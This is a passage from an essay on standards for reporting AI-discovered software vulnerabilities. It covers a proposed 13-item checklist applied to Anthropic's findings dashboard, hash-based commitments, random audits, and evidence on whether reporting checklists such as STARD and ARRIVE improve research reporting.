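> We ran the 3 March version of Model X on 40 C libraries in the harness described in our appendix, with 20 attempts per library, a limit of $25 per attempt and no human help after the first prompt. After merging duplicates, we had 2,400 findings in 34 libraries and none in the other six. A firm that we paid judged 100 randomly chosen findings. It classed 46 as vulnerabilities, 39 as ordinary bugs and 11 as false reports, and left 4 undecided. Precision was 46% (95% interval 37% to 56%). Recall is unknown. The firm may publish its verdicts without our approval.

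A developer might be reluctant to publish 46% next to a rival's unexplained 94%. But the example also shows that 85% of the sampled findings were real bugs, so readers can choose the figure that fits their purpose.

A third-party evaluation should cover all 13 items, because the outside evaluator has more time and is better placed to audit labels, run the baseline, and ask maintainers how long they spent. If a system card makes a claim about a danger threshold, it should also report the highest success rate compatible with each failed search (see the previous section).

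### The form filled in for Anthropic's dashboard

Anthropic publishes more about its vulnerability findings than most developers do, so its dashboard is a good test of the full list. The entries describe the 2 November 2026 version of the dashboard and its glossary.

| Item | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim, unit, duplicates | New flaws in open-source code; definitions of "candidate" and "duplicate" | A rule for when two reports are the same bug |
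| 2. Targets | 680 projects that received reports | Projects searched without a report |
| 3. Ground truth | Verdicts of outside firms | The firms' criteria for a real vulnerability |
| 4. Dates | Discovery dates of reported findings | End of each model's training data |
| 5. Model, harness, cost | "Mythos Preview and other Claude models" | Results by model, harness, human help, attempts, cost |
| 6. Stage counts | Candidate to patch, dated | Rejections by maintainers; counts by month of report |
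| 7. Precision | 94.2% of 6,376 reviewed | Random sample, interval, separate counts for ordinary bugs, known flaws and "won't fix" |
| 8. Recall | Nothing | A statement that it is unknown |
| 9. Triage | Nothing on hours or cost | Hours spent by firms and maintainers |
| 10. Severity | Claude against the firms for 1,868 findings | The same table for maintainers; reasons for ratings |
| 11. Baseline | Nothing | An older model or tool on the same code |
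| 12. Funding and access | The firms work with Anthropic | Terms of payment; the firms' right to publish |
| 13. Corrections | Dated notes; errors stay visible | Why the confirmed total rose faster than the reviewed total |

None of the 13 rows is complete, and three have nothing in the middle column. Anthropic probably has records of most of the missing information, such as which projects it searched, which model produced each finding and what the firms charged. Only the random sample, the baseline and the maintainers' hours would need much new work.

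Some of the missing information is available elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues describe the harness and give costs for a few targets, but readers can't tell how many of the 37,966 candidates came from that harness. Anthropic states in its disclosure policy that its reports generally reflect findings a human researcher has reviewed and confirmed. Yet the outside firms did not check 63% of the reports. Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed many of those, and a separate count for internal review would show how many.

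Before the ledger existed, outsiders had to infer what the programme had found from public CVE records. In April, VulnCheck found 75 records that mentioned Anthropic, 40 that credited its researchers and one that named Project Glasswing. Readers could have mistaken any of these counts for the number of flaws found.

### How to check a finding that nobody may read yet

Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but a developer can safely publish a hash of them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to create a second file that gives the same string.

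Suppose Claude finds the missing length check in `save_name`. Anthropic's procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Anthropic writes a document with the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far. The document also includes a hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw.
2. It calculates the document's hash, using a standard function called SHA-3-512, and adds the hash to the public ledger.
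3. It reports the flaw, and once the disclosure period ends, it publishes the document.
4. Anyone can calculate the hash of the published document and compare it with the one in the ledger.

If the document's hash matches the listed one, Anthropic hasn't changed the description or raised the severity since it listed the hash. A document containing only "OpenSC, buffer overflow" would be too short to stay secret, because an attacker could hash every likely pair of project and flaw type until one matched.

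A hash doesn't prove that the hashed document describes a real vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues, who published Anthropic's first hashes for Mythos in April, acknowledge that the hashed files "could be empty". A hash also doesn't prove who found the flaw, or whether a model found it without help.

The ledger's "date committed" is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated the hash or first listed it. To date an entry, an outsider can rely only on a copy that somebody else saved. For example, a message on a public mailing list recorded on 23 May that the ledger had up to 1,611 entries. An independent timestamping service could provide the same evidence for every entry.

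The most serious weakness is selective opening. A dishonest developer could publish hashes of 1,000 guesses and open only the 50 that turned out to be right. Anthropic's rules partly prevent this because Anthropic never removes a hash, so readers can count the failures. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, readers see only the hash and the date, and can't learn what was wrong with the finding. Most of the 37,966 candidates have no hash, since the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

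A report that lists unpublished findings as hashes also needs a deadline for publishing the documents behind them. In April, Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. The ledger doesn't show when unopened entries were reported, so outsiders can't easily tell which are late. In June, Garrity counted ten findings past Anthropic's 90-day window.

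A stronger method is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing why. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) used one to prove that old versions of two widely used programs contained vulnerabilities, including the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, without showing the inputs that exploit them. Unlike a hash, this proves that the vulnerability exists. But somebody has to express the broken security rule mathematically, which is easier for a memory error than for a flawed login rule. The method also saves work by revealing some information about which parts of the program run, which might help an attacker if the flaw is unpatched.

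A random audit would be simpler. An independent evaluator could choose 100 unopened hashes at random, read the documents in confidence, test the findings and publish only the totals. If all 100 were real, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of real findings in the whole ledger would be about 96%. Anthropic couldn't improve the result by choosing which findings to show. The audit would combine the hashes with STREAM's idea of having an outside body vouch for secret evidence.

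### Do reporting checklists work?

STARD has improved reporting slightly. Bossuyt and colleagues cite a review that found studies reported an average of 1.4 more items after the 2003 list appeared.

*European Radiology* began encouraging authors to follow STARD in 2017. Its average paper reported 15.1 of 29 items in 2015 and 16.3 in 2019 (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022, *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting...?*). *Radiology* made reporting checklists compulsory in 2016, and the median number of items reported rose from 18.0 to 19.5 (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2023, *Has the quality of reporting improved...?*). Neither study had a comparison group, so reporting may have been improving anyway. An older study, *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies*, found better reporting after STARD for two kinds of heart scan and no change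 for the third.

The averages hide large differences between items. These are the shares of papers in *Radiology* that reported five of them:

| Item | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram | 38% | 96% |
| How researchers selected patients | 56% | 93% |
| Reference standard, in enough detail to repeat | 62% | 63% |
| Handling of undecided results | 28% | 22% |
| Full table of test results against the reference standard | 5% | 11% |

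Authors added the diagram, which an editor can check at a glance, but mostly left out the table from which a reader could recalculate the accuracy. AI developers may well do the same. Anthropic's dashboard has the equivalent of a flow diagram, but no breakdown of the firms' verdicts. All 27 papers from 2019 described the scan well enough to repeat it, but only 17 described the reference standard that well. The equivalent would be a system card that describes the model at length but includes little about who judged its findings.

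The best evidence on whether simply asking for a checklist improves reporting comes from animal research. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* into two groups and, for one group, requested a completed ARRIVE checklist, which covers the reporting of animal experiments. No accepted paper in either group complied fully. Of 38 detailed items, only the description of how the animals were kept improved, from 52% to 74%.

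Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, which probably explains much of the failure. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined three papers that came with such a checklist, and the answers didn't always match the text. Hair and colleagues cite better results from ten *Nature* journals that made a checklist compulsory at the first revision. This fits the view that authors comply when an editor can hold up publication, though the comparison wasn't randomised.

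A vulnerability checklist needs someone with the authority to send back incomplete reports. For system cards, that could be the EU's AI Office or a customer who won't buy without the figures the checklist requires. Checking is quick, since Stahl and colleagues needed only about 20 minutes to score a paper on 29 items.

### Secrecy, cost, gaming and speed

Developers have good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, and Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing technical details. Most of the 13 items are totals, dates and prices, which don't tell an attacker where to look. The list of targets is an exception, because an entry such as "12 critical flaws, none patched" would direct attackers to a particular project. A developer could list the projects it searched and give the number of findings per project only as a distribution, then publish the count for each project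 after the flaws are patched.

The minimum costs a modest amount to report, but the full list is expensive. At Contrast's wage of $72 an hour, judging 100 findings would cost $3,600 if each took half an hour and $28,800 if each took four hours. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on its thousand runs through OpenBSD, so judging the sample could cost more than the search. That seems a fair price for a claim in a launch announcement, but it could be too much for a volunteer or a small research group, who can write "not measured" instead. Running a baseline on an equal budget roughly doubles the cost of the search, so it belongs in the full list, not the minimum.

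A developer could also complete every item honestly and still produce a flattering result. It could search only neglected software, where flaws are easy to find, or have the model discard every doubtful finding before the count begins. Discarding doubtful findings is legitimate because it saves triage time, but it raises precision and lowers recall, so the developer should report both. It is harder to detect when a developer chooses the targets or the definition of a vulnerability after seeing the results. A hash can help here too, if the developer writes down the targets, sampling rule and criteria before the search, publishes a hash of that plan, and releases the plan with the results. STARD includes registration for the same reason, though only five of the 27 papers in *Radiology* gave a registration number.

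Models change quickly, and a full evaluation may describe a version that the developer has already replaced. The same problem arose when the STARD checklist was extended to AI. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) presents a longer checklist with items specific to AI tests. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* warns that the length of STARD-AI may discourage use and that the technology may outpace the checklist.

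That is a good reason to keep the minimum short and to choose items that don't depend on how a particular model works. Attempts, targets, verdicts and hours will mean the same thing for next year's models. An old evaluation also becomes more useful if the evaluator keeps the code, the budget and the sampling rule, because the same test can then be run on a new model. Anthropic's dashboard combines the findings of several models, so readers can't tell whether the newer ones are better, even after a year of updates.
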